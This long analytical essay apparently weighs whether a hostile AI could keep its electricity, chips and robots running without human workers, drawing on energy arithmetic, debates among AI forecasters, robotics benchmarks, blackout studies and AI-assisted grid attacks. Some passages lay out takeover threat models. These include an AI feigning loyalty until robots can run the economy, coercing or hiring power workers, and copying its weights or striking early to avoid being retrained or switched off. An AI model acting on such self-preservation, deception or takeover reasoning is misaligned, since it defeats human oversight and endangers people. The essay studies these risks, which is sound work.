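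Losing power reduces what an AI can do. If only one 130-kilowatt rack kept running at New Carlisle, about one eight-thousandth of the site's computing power would remain, and the number of copies of the AI would fall by a similar factor. Each copy could run at its usual speed on good chips, but much more slowly on scavenged ones. The loss would affect training most. A run that takes three months on 100 megawatts would take about 190 years on 130 kilowatts, even if the smaller machine had enough memory. The AI could still write software and adjust small models, but it could not realistically train a successor of its own size.

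### The smallest useful site

The panels for a solar-powered site depend on the load P and the capacity factor c, which is average output as a share of the maximum:

panel capacity = P ÷ c

One of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, which holds 72 chips, draws roughly 130 kilowatts. Running it on solar power would take 650 kilowatts of panels at a capacity factor of 20%. Modern panels produce at least 200 watts per square metre in full sun, so they would cover about 3,250 square metres, a bit less than half a football pitch. Batteries would have to store about 2 megawatt-hours to run the rack through 15 or 16 hours of darkness and weak light.

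| Computing | Power draw | Solar capacity | Panel area | Batteries for one night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop with very large memory | 0.2 kW | 1 kW | 5 m² | 3 kWh |
| Server with eight AI chips | 14 kW | 70 kW | 350 m² | 0.2 MWh |
| One rack | 130 kW | 650 kW | 3,250 m² | 2 MWh |
| 1 GW campus | 1 GW | 5 GW | 25 km² | 15 GWh |

These figures are somewhat too low. Cooling and battery losses might add a quarter to the load, and a solar farm takes two or three times as much land as its panels because the rows need space between them. A gigawatt campus would cover roughly the area of Manhattan. Its 15 gigawatt-hours of batteries would be about 14 times what the developer Joule plans for its huge off-grid campus in Utah.

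Weather matters more than any of this. A 20% capacity factor is a reasonable yearly average in a sunny place, but German panels manage only 2% or 3% in December, so the rack would need about eight times as many panels there. Running through three dark days would take about 10 megawatt-hours of storage. Unlike a hospital, though, an AI can tolerate interruptions, so it could shut down every night and restart each morning from the weights on its drives, with almost no batteries.

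One rack is also more than enough to run a leading open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, has about a trillion parameters, mostly stored at four bits (half a byte) each, so its files take up roughly 600 gigabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2,300 gigabytes of memory, so it could hold a model three times as large and still have space for the model's working data.

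Such a server draws about 14 kilowatts and can run dozens of conversations at once. The solar panels from about ten American houses would power it. A model can also run on less power if it runs more slowly. In 2025, hobbyists ran a 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on one Apple desktop computer, which drew about 200 watts and produced a few words a second or somewhat more. An open-weight model therefore needs very little electricity to keep running.

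### The exchange under Byrnes's essay

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes published the essay *Foom and Doom 1*, which predicts a kind of AI that learns more like a brain and needs very little computing, perhaps one chip for the equivalent of one person. In the comments, a reader objected that an AI could not outlast modern industry, because robots and solar-powered chips depend on long supply chains and would stop working within weeks or months without them. Unless AI had automated the economy first, the reader argued, it might need 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots.

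Byrnes replied with a thought experiment. Everyone on Earth suddenly dies, but one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann keeps running on a solar-powered chip and controls two robots. The robots collect more chips and solar panels, and each new set runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scavenged parts and repair one another. Solar cells last 30 years, and Byrnes thought that carefully kept chips could last for decades. The AI would take a long time to recreate chip manufacturing, but no humans would be left to put it under time pressure. It could also use slower and simpler methods than today's industry, which has optimised for cost.

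The reader answered that the generators would break within weeks or months and that the AI would have no power after two weeks at most. Byrnes replied that the solar panel was there so the AI would not need the grid. He granted that many home solar systems shut down in a blackout, but thought a resourceful engineer could get around this with car batteries and ordinary parts. The reader had missed that the AI was independent of the grid, and conceded that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully, but still held that a takeover would take time if the AI had to solve its logistics first.

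The concession is right about electricity, and the example is easy to correct. A single 400-watt panel averages 80 watts, enough to run a 700-watt chip for less than three hours a day. Ten panels with batteries would power the chip around the clock, and a few more would charge the robots.

However, Byrnes's guess that big data centres contained hundreds of millions of usable spare chips is too high. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. Growth of 3.3 times a year would bring this to about 50 million by the end of 2026. That is still a very large stock for an AI that starts with one chip. Even if Heninger is right that chips last only five to seven years in normal use, the AI could replace each one thousands of times, provided the spares survived in storage and the robots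 could install them.

The assumption about capability per watt is more doubtful. Chips that can run a useful model cannot yet run one that matches von Neumann and keeps learning from its mistakes. Efficiency is improving fast, which helps Byrnes's case. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in raw computing, which means each unit of computing did about 1.8 times as much work for AI agents. But the IEA adds that reasoning and agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply, and planning the repair of an industrial economy would be such a task.

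The thought experiment also begins with two robots that can do skilled repairs, and its argument depends mostly on them. If both broke before they had built a third, the AI would still have solar power for decades but couldn't replace a failed fan. Byrnes cites a cheap robot built by students that could vacuum and cook a meal under human control. Repairing another robot with parts from a scrapyard is much harder, and after a few failures the AI would have no working robots left.

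### Gwern's argument about one working site

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, has argued in forum comments that AIs need only one working place to start from, so the whole grid is the wrong thing to measure. The world contains many solar panels and power plants, and an AI running in a data centre next to a nuclear plant might have no reason to care what happened to the rest of the American grid. It would also have thought about the problem beforehand, and could store energy, build its own facilities while people still found that profitable, and shut down the grid in a controlled way instead of letting it crash. Gwern adds that every step towards local power, clean energy and automation weakens the argument that AI would die with humanity.

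The logic is sound as far as it goes. If each of n sites has an independent chance p of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, shows 76 of the largest AI sites in operation. If each had an independent 1% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be 53%, rising to 98% if each had a 5% chance. Small solar-powered computers would add many more chances, so a low survival rate for the typical data centre is weak evidence about whether AI as a whole would survive.

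But the chances are not independent. Most on-site plants depend on gas, so the same loss of staff would stop nearly all of them within a few days of one another. If no site had robots that could maintain it, adding more sites would not help. Gwern's nuclear example is also weaker than it looks. He thought nuclear plants could run by themselves for weeks or months, which is longer than Una's operators expected, and their reactors would probably stop if the rest of the grid failed.

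Gwern's argument works best for an AI that has prepared. It could choose a site with solar or hydro power, stock it with chips, inverters and pumps, and test the whole system while technicians were still available to fix it. An unprepared AI would have a few days to find a suitable site before most of its computers stopped, and the site would already need to have a machine that could connect the solar panels.

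## Who would keep the power on: robots, AI and human helpers

Gas plants, solar farms and single server racks with a few solar panels all need repairs, and in December 2026 people do nearly all of that work. Robots inspect some power lines and can replace a small part on a line under an operator's direction, but nobody has shown a robot rebuilding a line after a storm. A hostile AI would therefore depend on human workers today, and its easiest way to keep its electricity on would be to leave them in their jobs. How long it would need them depends on how soon machines can do the work, and informed estimates differ by decades.

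### What self-sufficiency requires

In January 2026 Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a more concrete milestone than "artificial general intelligence", which people define in many ways. To go on multiplying without any humans, AI systems would have to do several kinds of work:

- Robots would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power equipment that runs the chips and the buildings that house them.
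- To make more copies, the AI systems could at first shrink their models or write more efficient code, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. Later they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants.
- To keep growing, they would need new sources of energy and materials as the old ones ran short, and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

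An AI's ability to maintain a power plant through robots would not be enough if the plant's owner still employed people, because there would be few robots at the plant on the day the people died. Cotra sees this as an advantage of the definition, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own production as soon as AI can do the work. She doubts that regulation, company culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. She also expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the last few people are.

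A later post in Planned Obsolescence describes three milestones in automating an industry. An industry reaches "adequacy" when it would still produce something with all the people removed. Farming has not reached it, because tractors and harvesters multiply what a farmer can produce but would harvest nothing without people. At "parity", losing the AI systems would slow the industry more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left.

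Cotra applies these milestones separately to AI research and to AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants. She thinks research is close to adequacy and could reach supremacy about three years after that. The resulting AI systems would probably learn trades such as mining and electrical engineering from far less data than current models need. Production would then mainly require building enough machines for the AI to operate.

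An AI that only wanted to survive could manage with much less. It would need machines just good enough to keep some solar panels and a few racks running at one site, using parts already in storage. It could put off rebuilding the supply chain, including mining quartz, until its spare chips ran out.

### How long chips and robots would last

There is little public data on how long AI chips last if they run until they fail, partly because owners replace them when better ones come out. Heninger's estimate was five to seven years. Meta's Llama 3 training run gives a rough check. About 220 of its interruptions came from faults in the chips or their memory, so with 16,384 chips over 54 days the yearly fault rate was

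(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9%

If 9% of the chips failed for good each year, the number left after t years would be

N = N₀ × 0.91ᵗ

where N₀ is the number at the start. About 52% would still work after seven years, 39% after ten and 15% after twenty. A site that began with 10,000 chips would still have 72, enough to fill one large rack, after about 52 years.

The 9% rate is probably too high for new chips, since some of those faults would have cleared after a restart. It may be too low for old ones, because parts wear out faster as they age. If every chip died after exactly six years of use, an AI could keep one 72-chip rack running for 60 years with 720 chips, leaving most of them switched off until they were needed. Parts also deteriorate in storage, so a careful AI would want more than 720, but a large campus has many times that number. Chip failure would therefore take decades to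 threaten an AI that can run on one rack, but an AI that wanted to keep a whole campus running could lose half its computing in about seven years.

Fans, pumps and power supplies would probably fail sooner, and someone or something would have to replace them. Robots could do it, but robots break too. If each robot works for W hours before it fails, and each repair takes R hours of another robot's time, the fleet uses a share R ÷ W of its labour to repair itself. If the robots failed after every 168 hours of work and took 8 hours to fix, repairs would take only about 5% of the fleet's labour. At one part per repair, each robot would also need up to 52 replacement parts a year, so a thousand robots would need up to about 52,000. A well-stocked warehouse could supply these for a while, but after that the robots would need a factory.

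### The Cotra–Lee debate

In 2026 Asterisk published a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee about when self-sufficient AI will arrive. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

In Lee's experience as a reporter, physical products spread slowly even when they work. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour, were bringing people lunch. He wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company is now far bigger, but the robots are still not everywhere, although he does not think they needed any major technological breakthrough. Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but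 predicting how long the remaining 1% would take proved very hard. Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to go from a humanoid prototype with all the important human abilities to 100 million or more cheap, repairable robots. He does not think that prototype exists yet.

Much of the disagreement is about whether robots can match human hands. Lee pointed out that a human hand has many touch sensors and moves precisely, while robots that can dance still have trouble picking something up without crushing it. The interviewer, Clara Collier, mentioned roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors to record what human hands feel. Lee added that living tissue heals, and that steel and plastic may never match it for some tasks, just as aircraft engineers still cannot build a bird.

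Cotra leans towards thinking that robots are held back mostly by their software. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, and she thinks better software could make them useful. If annual production started at 10,000 and doubled every year, it would pass 10 million after ten years. Lee agreed that such growth is fairly predictable once it begins, but said that repair is a separate problem. Nobody would buy a robot that had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor.

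That is a good reason to expect slow commercial adoption, but it matters less for survival, as Lee partly recognised. He said that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could get by with robots that broke down once a week, by constantly repairing or replacing them. Cotra also suggested that AI might skip humanoids by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. She did not think this was very unlikely, while Lee thought it might take decades.

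They also disagreed about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving behind the machines and the textbooks. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories without the thousands of workers who know how particular machines behave. Cotra replied that companies will already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating those workers' jobs is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

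Lee was not sure that automating chip factories further would be profitable, because they have probably automated most of their routine work already and replacing the remaining people might not make them run much faster. Cotra answered that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, already can't supply as many as AI companies want. Automation could help it build more factories in places without enough trained workers. Lee accepted that companies would try to automate.

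Cotra's economic argument is much stronger for chip factories than for their suppliers. Collier noted that thousands of upstream products go into a chip and few are as profitable to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this work. Language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at about the same time because they trained on very broad data, and she thinks robots could learn physical trades in the same way. That is plausible, but her forecast depends heavily on it, since specialised automation would be slow to reach every mine and chemical plant.

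Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee did not object, but nobody has made a proper count. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole chain and track the number as it falls, because once it reached thousands or hundreds, a small group of people, coerced or willing, could keep an AI running.

She also asked about a halfway stage in which people wearing earpieces and head-mounted cameras do unskilled physical work as an AI directs them. Lee thought a society could run like this a decade or more before robots could do everything, but that it would need far more people than the thousand Cotra suggested. Somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile to do the 1% of the job that its machines cannot, and people are likewise needed at telephone poles and in crawl spaces all over the world.

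Cotra and Lee each named evidence that would change their minds. Cotra would watch trends in the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids produced, and she would move her forecast later if general-purpose robot control stagnated for the next couple of years. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, what they cost and how easily their owners can repair them. If specialised machines took over 95% to 99% of most jobs and few humanoids appeared, Lee would conclude that people were still essential, while Cotra would count it as progress because fewer people would be keeping the AI running.

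### General-purpose robots in late 2026

The evidence from autumn 2026 strongly favours Cotra on control software. Earlier that year, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, though they could complete real tasks by supervising a controller trained for that robot. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that Astra could specify the exact positions a robot's gripper should move to, and that it briefly led a ranking that included specialised robot models. But it paused for seconds at a time to think, which made it too slow for most jobs.

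Playground, which evaluates robot software, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that the best system's odds of beating a reference model in its index rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the year before. On the five benchmarks Playground has followed longest, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%. But most of the tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

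XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, tests models on real hardware by having them control a two-armed robot through 16 tasks, 30 times each. The average success rate was 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra and 41.2% two months later with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The newer model tied a knot in a rope. It also spread out a T-shirt, a task that earlier models had failed in all 143 valid attempts. Ropes and cloth are hard to handle because they change shape as the robot moves them, as do the cables that line crews work with.

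AI models' performance at controlling robots is still very uneven, and a long way from what working on a damaged substation in the rain would require. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models control of a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, kept its notes and code, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scenes, and fitted a part onto a cart at a conveyor belt every time. But all the models together put only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

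The best factory result involves a much narrower job. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new robot-control model from Google DeepMind. Apptronik's humanoid robots used it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany to pick metal brackets out of bulk bins and place them in containers in the order the line needed. They succeeded 96% of the time. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts it counted, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line was moving.

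A 96% success rate is less impressive in a long job. If a repair had 50 steps, each with a 96% chance of success, and any failure ended the job, the robot would finish only

0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 13%

of the time. If it could notice each failure and try that step once more, the chance per step would rise to 99.84% and the chance of finishing to about 92%. Recovering from mistakes therefore matters more than a few extra points of accuracy. In a warehouse a dropped bracket does no harm, but in high-voltage work a first mistake can destroy the equipment, and then there is nothing to retry.

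Touch may be less of a problem than Lee thought. A roboticist who set a series of challenges for humanoids told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" robots that rely on vision (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*). He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but robots from Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone, after training on more video demonstrations. These results provide little evidence about durability, Lee's other main concern, because a robot can pass a benchmark and still wear out in a month.

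### Robots on power lines and AI in control rooms

Power companies are buying robots in large numbers, especially in China. State Grid, which runs the grid in most of the country, planned to buy about 8,500 in 2026 for 6.8 billion yuan, or roughly a billion dollars, according to Yang in *China plans to invest billions on a robot army to run its power grid*. Li's breakdown of the plan in *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout* gives an idea of which jobs are hard. It lists 5,000 four-legged inspection robots at an average of 300,000 yuan each, 3,000 two-armed robots for handling equipment at 600,000 yuan, and 500 humanoids for work on live lines at 5 million yuan. China has about 100,000 substations, so the order amounts to about one robot for every twelve of them. Chinese utilities want their operations to be mostly autonomous by 2030.

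Inspection is the furthest along. China Southern Power Grid, the country's other main grid company, says robots have replaced more than 80% of repetitive manual inspection at one bureau in Guangzhou, as 林 reports in *电网引入具身智能，机器人上岗解放高危人力还有多远* (2026). The company also uses a snake-like robot, described in People's Daily Online's *Snake-like robot crawls along power lines to inspect safety* (2026), that crawls along power lines by itself and is meant to find faults that people and drones miss.

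Robots have also done physical work on power lines, mostly with people in charge. In August 2025, a robot in the Chinese city of Zhenjiang replaced a damaged insulator on a live 10-kilovolt line in 20 minutes. It could locate the wires and plan its own movements, but operators could direct it from the ground with a handheld terminal, according to China Daily's *State Grid Zhenjiang Power Supply Company deploys robot for live-line repair* (2025). Xinhua's *Robot takes on high-voltage maintenance in China's Luoyang* (2026) shows similar work on another 10-kilovolt line this November. Both are local lines, which carry a small fraction of the voltage of long-distance ones, tens of times lower. Hydro-Québec's *Inspection and maintenance innovations for power transmission systems* describes a remotely operated vehicle that removes ice from lines, and RoboticsTomorrow (2026) describes machines that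 attach spacers and bird markers.

In November, China Southern held a contest that tested robots with less human help. Of the 93 teams that entered, 15 reached the practical round at a training site. Their robots had to inspect a substation, switch off equipment in an emergency and test for voltage before a meter replacement. Several teams said that real sites were much harder than their laboratories, where the floor and the equipment are always as expected (林, 2026, *机器人走上作业一线！电力行业首个具身智能应用大赛开启实操*). Many of the teams failed at the cabinet doors, which *机器人投入电力现场* (林, 2026) attributes to poor decision-making over a long task. A robot had to find the right cabinet, open it, follow the switching procedure, close it and return. People in the industry expect large-scale use to take several more years.

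The table compares this progress with the jobs that keep a grid running.

| Job | State of automation in December 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting lines and substations | Robots do much of it at some sites | Wider use, and recovery from falls and obstacles |
| Replacing a small part on a local line | Robots do it with operators on the ground | Judgement when something unexpected happens |
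| Switching equipment in a substation | Contest and pilot stage | Reliability over many steps |
| Rebuilding a line after a storm | No public demonstration without a crew | Nearly everything beyond inspection |
| Replacing a large transformer | No public demonstration without a crew | Heavy transport, assembly and testing |

After a storm, a crew may have to clear fallen trees, make sure the line is dead, dig a hole for a new pole, and lift and connect the wires. Every site is different, and the ground may be flooded or steep. Installing a large replacement transformer can take weeks, because a team has to attach its terminals and coolers, dry its insulation, fill it with oil and test it. Machines already do the lifting in both jobs, but people drive them and decide what to do next. At the current pace, robots may soon help with parts of this work, but they are probably years away from doing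 all of it in any weather without human help, even if Cotra is right.

AI is closer to replacing people in control rooms. In July China Southern Power Grid (2026) demonstrated an AI agent that wrote a complete planning report for a local network, including a risk assessment, in ten minutes, though it did not control the network live. France's grid operator, RTE, has run competitions since 2019 in which AI agents manage a simulated grid by switching lines and adjusting power plant output. Utilities have good safety reasons to keep people in charge of real grids, so official use probably lags well behind what the best models could do.

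### Paying, persuading or coercing people

The main reply to the staffing argument is that an AI could rely on human workers, since line crews and plant operators already keep data centres supplied with electricity. An AI running inside a company, or hidden on computers that somebody else pays for, would get its power without having to deal with them. For unusual jobs, such as moving chips to a new building or connecting solar panels, it could hire contractors who had no reason to ask who the client was.

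Some people might help knowingly. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about the next few years of AI development, US defence officials worry less about a rogue AI acting alone than about one working with America's adversaries. *AI 2027* compares such an alliance to that of Hernán Cortés, who escaped from the Aztec capital, allied with rival cities and came back to destroy it with a mostly native army. An AI with a state on its side would have the use of that state's power plants, repair crews and soldiers, and no one outside the country could easily switch it off.

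Coercion has worked at power plants too, at least for a time. Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022. Its Ukrainian staff kept working under armed guard, and the plant supplied Ukraine's grid until September. But many workers left or refused to sign contracts with the new management. By early 2024 the plant had about 4,500 workers, down from 11,500 before the war, and all its reactors had stopped generating. Skilled workers will often keep dangerous equipment safe for whoever is in charge, but an occupier who needs them for years has trouble retaining them.

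The AI could also wait. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the AI systems appear loyal while they help governments build robot factories, and they kill nearly everyone in 2030, after the robots can run the economy without people. People want the factories because they are profitable and because rival countries are building them, so the AI systems don't have to enslave anyone or even deceive anyone about the factories.

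This reply changes the timing of a takeover more than its possibility. An AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself if its power ran out before its machines could take over maintaining the supply. Better robots and larger stocks of parts would speed up that handover, while spare equipment and local power would keep the electricity on for longer, and people might provide all of these for their own reasons. A patient AI would wait until its machines could be ready in time. The staffing argument therefore gives a rough earliest date for an extinction that the AI would survive. It gives no such date for AI taking control of governments or armies, because the power workers would still be there.

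The gap between those two dates could be long. *AI 2027* gave median dates for artificial general intelligence between 2028 and 2035, while Lee's median for self-sufficiency is around 2076. Someone who accepts both forecasts would expect AI to rely on people for physical work for four decades or more after it could match them at most mental work. The gap might be a few years or less on Cotra's forecast.

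### Where the reply is weak

People who keep an AI running need food, medicine, transport and a reason to come to work. If tens of millions of workers sustain today's AI systems, many more people sustain those workers. An AI that relied on them would have to leave much of society working, which rules out the sudden mass killing that Yudkowsky described and gives people time to resist. An AI that ran on one rack with a warehouse of spares would need far fewer people, but it would lose most of its power to influence the world.

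The helpers would also have more bargaining power once they knew they were working for a hostile AI. They might strike, refuse tasks or deliberately make bad repairs. The occupiers of Zaporizhzhia had soldiers to guard the workers, but a rogue AI would need to find people or armed machines to do this and keep them loyal. Lee hoped that people would not put up with taking orders through an earpiece. Some would, for money or out of fear, but it is hard to say whether enough of the right specialists would do so for years.

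Waiting is also risky for the AI, because researchers might discover its aims, a rival AI might act first, or the developer might retrain it or switch it off. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra had overtaken it. A model in that position could not expect to still be in use when the robots were ready. It might count on its successors to share its aims, or try to copy its weights to computers its developer did not control. If it expected neither to work, it might attempt a takeover early, even if that left it with only a few months of power, rather than accept certain replacement.

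## What a long blackout does to people

People depend on the grid at least as much as AI does, and most homes have no backup power. In a blackout of several days, many people would lose phones, water and medical care before a well-equipped data centre ran out of diesel. A hostile AI, or people using AI, might cause such a blackout deliberately.

### The first two weeks

*Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2010), one of the most thorough official studies, was written for the German parliament's technology assessment office. It examines a hypothetical blackout lasting at least two weeks across several German states, and concludes that the result would be close to a catastrophe.

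Home phones stop working almost at once, and callers usually overload the mobile network within minutes. In the United States, according to Crump, batteries keep most telecommunications sites running for 4 to 8 hours, and generators keep critical sites running for a day or two. Radio lasts longest, because broadcasters have larger fuel reserves and many people own battery-powered sets.

Most petrol stations close because their pumps need electricity, and private traffic falls sharply after the first 24 hours. Ambulances and repair crews then run short of fuel too.

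How long tap water lasts in a blackout depends on where people live. Most German waterworks have stored water and emergency power for no more than a few hours. Germany also has 5,200 emergency wells, or only one for every 16,000 people. Large cities in Texas have to store about 750 litres for each connection, half of it under pressure or high enough to flow without pumps. Crump estimates that this would last about two days, or three to four with the utilities' own generators. When the water stops, toilets block, disease spreads more easily, and firefighters have less water just as people start cooking and heating with open flames.

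Shops sell out within a few days. Regional warehouses hold large stocks of food, but much of it is frozen, and few warehouses have emergency power for more than two days. Farm generators usually run out of fuel after 24 hours, and pigs and chickens kept in sheds of several thousand may die within hours of losing ventilation.

Hospitals have generators, but most doctors' offices and pharmacies do not. As dialysis centres and nursing homes close, their patients go to hospitals that are trying to discharge people. Insulin, blood and dialysis fluid run short during the first week. Petermann and colleagues expect that by the end of that week many people will have died and nobody will be able to manage the situation without outside supplies and staff.

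A long blackout also slows efforts to restore power. Crump points out that coal trains stop when railway signals fail, and that workers may be unable to reach the power plants or find out what to do there.

These are forecasts, since Germany has had no such blackout in modern times. Petermann and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had hardly modelled the effects on water supply or studied how people would behave. The study is 16 years old, and people now rely more on mobile phones and electronic payment. In a 2024 article on civil protection in the German journal APuZ, Wolfram Geier and Peter Lauwe consider a long and widespread blackout unlikely, despite growing risks from natural disasters, cyberattacks and war.

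### Deaths in Texas and Spain

According to the local news publisher Community Impact (2022), millions of people in Texas had no power or water for days during freezing weather in February 2021. The grid did not collapse. The state's final count was 246 deaths in 77 counties (Svitek 2022).

Insurance Journal (2022) lists the causes of death. Hypothermia killed 161 people, 125 of them aged 60 or older. Another 25 died because an existing illness got worse, for example when they lost access to dialysis or oxygen. Carbon monoxide, a common danger when people run generators or burn fuel indoors, killed 19. Another 22 people died on icy roads, 10 in fires, and 9 from falls and other injuries.

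This is a count of storm deaths, so it includes some that would have happened even with the power on, such as most of the road deaths. It probably also misses many storm deaths. In May 2021, when the official figure was 151, BuzzFeed News estimated the true number at four or five times that, or roughly 600 to 750.

*Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* comes closer to isolating the effect of the outages, because it compares nursing homes that went through the same storm. The study covers 1,174 homes in Texas, 231 of which reported losing power or water. Losing either was associated with a death rate 0.13 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.23). The increase is small in absolute terms, but these residents had staff to look after them, unlike many older people living alone.

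The effect of the Iberian blackout of April 2025 is less clear. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez et al., 2025) compared deaths in Spain with the number a statistical model predicted. It estimated 147 extra deaths over three days, 4.2% more than expected, but the confidence interval ran from 35 fewer deaths to 330 more. The rise among people aged 65 to 84 was clearer, at 94 extra deaths. The researchers could not say whether the blackout caused this rise, because they had seen similar ones in other years. Media reports attributed ten deaths directly to the blackout.

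Spain lost power for about half a day in mild weather, while many Texans had no heating for days in severe cold. The length of an outage and the temperature outside probably matter more than the number of people without power.

### The same blackout in a data centre

The table compares the German and American timelines with a data centre that has two days of diesel at full load.

| Time | People in the area | The data centre |
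|---|---|---|
| First minutes | Electric trains stop, home phones fail and mobile networks overload | Batteries power the servers until the generators start |
| First day | Most petrol stations close, and some nursing homes and dialysis centres evacuate | Runs normally |
| Days two to four | Taps run dry in many cities and shops run out of food | Needs more fuel or has to reduce its load |
| End of first week | Medical care breaks down | Off, unless it has reduced its load or received fuel |

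In a long blackout, customers cannot use cash machines or pay by card. But Petermann and colleagues expect banks and exchanges to go on processing payments between themselves for a long time, using emergency power or computers outside the affected area. An AI company could similarly move its work to another region.

A data centre could also last through the whole two-week German scenario by doing less. The 100-megawatt site in the earlier diesel example had 1.25 million litres of fuel. Spread over 336 hours at 0.26 litres per kilowatt-hour, that would supply

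1,250,000 ÷ (0.26 × 336) ≈ 14,300 kilowatts

or about 14% of the normal load. People cannot economise to the same extent, because somebody on a ventilator needs it all day.

But the data centre would lose most of its local users, and possibly its outside connections. Some sites cool their computers by evaporating city water, which might run out before the diesel did.

People would also control the fuel deliveries. The diesel that runs a 100-megawatt data centre for an hour would run a 2-megawatt hospital for about two days. Petermann and colleagues recommend giving hospitals priority for fuel, and a government that did so would probably leave most data centres with only the fuel already in their tanks.

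### Attacks on power systems using AI

In August 2026 five US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, warned that hackers were using AI-generated code against industrial control equipment in American infrastructure. The agencies called this "reconnaissance and capability development" (Paganini, 2026, *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks*). The activity was connected to a series of attacks on water systems, in which hackers changed the water pressure in some towns and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution.

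Hackers also shut down a small British power plant for four days in July. *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Telegraph blamed a group linked to Iran. There is no public evidence that the hackers used AI. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) notes that the shutdown did not affect the wider British supply. Experts told Sabin that AI has reduced the time and expertise hackers need to understand specialised equipment and exploit existing weaknesses, but has not fundamentally changed how they get into such systems.

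The FBI said on 5 December that hackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against several infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October (Skinner 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, including some on infrastructure operators. No agency appears to have blamed a blackout on AI.

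Tests suggest that the danger is growing. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes how Frenos, a cybersecurity company, gave ten AI models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. In 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, three models succeeded about 90% of the time, while three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded only 18% to 32% of the time. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36% of attempts, which is worrying because its developer cannot withdraw it once people have downloaded it. Frenos did not name the models, and it tested plans rather than real attacks. However, it guided the models with fairly simple software, so better tools might raise the scores.

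Because of the N−1 rule, a plan that can disable one plant is far from enough to cause a national blackout. AI would change this most by letting a small group attack many sites at once. The same abilities also help defenders. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) describes how the US Department of Energy uses AI to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another.

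*Bit2Watt* (2026) reports that a customer renting computing in an AI data centre could destabilise the local power supply, which could interrupt the computing. The evidence comes from mathematical analysis, simulations and experiments on AI chips and grid-connected solar inverters. It does not establish that anyone could black out a large grid this way.

### RAND's exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise called "Robot Insurgency" to explore how officials might respond if an AI attacked infrastructure on its own initiative. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the exercise, which began in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 participants played senior US officials advising the president. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

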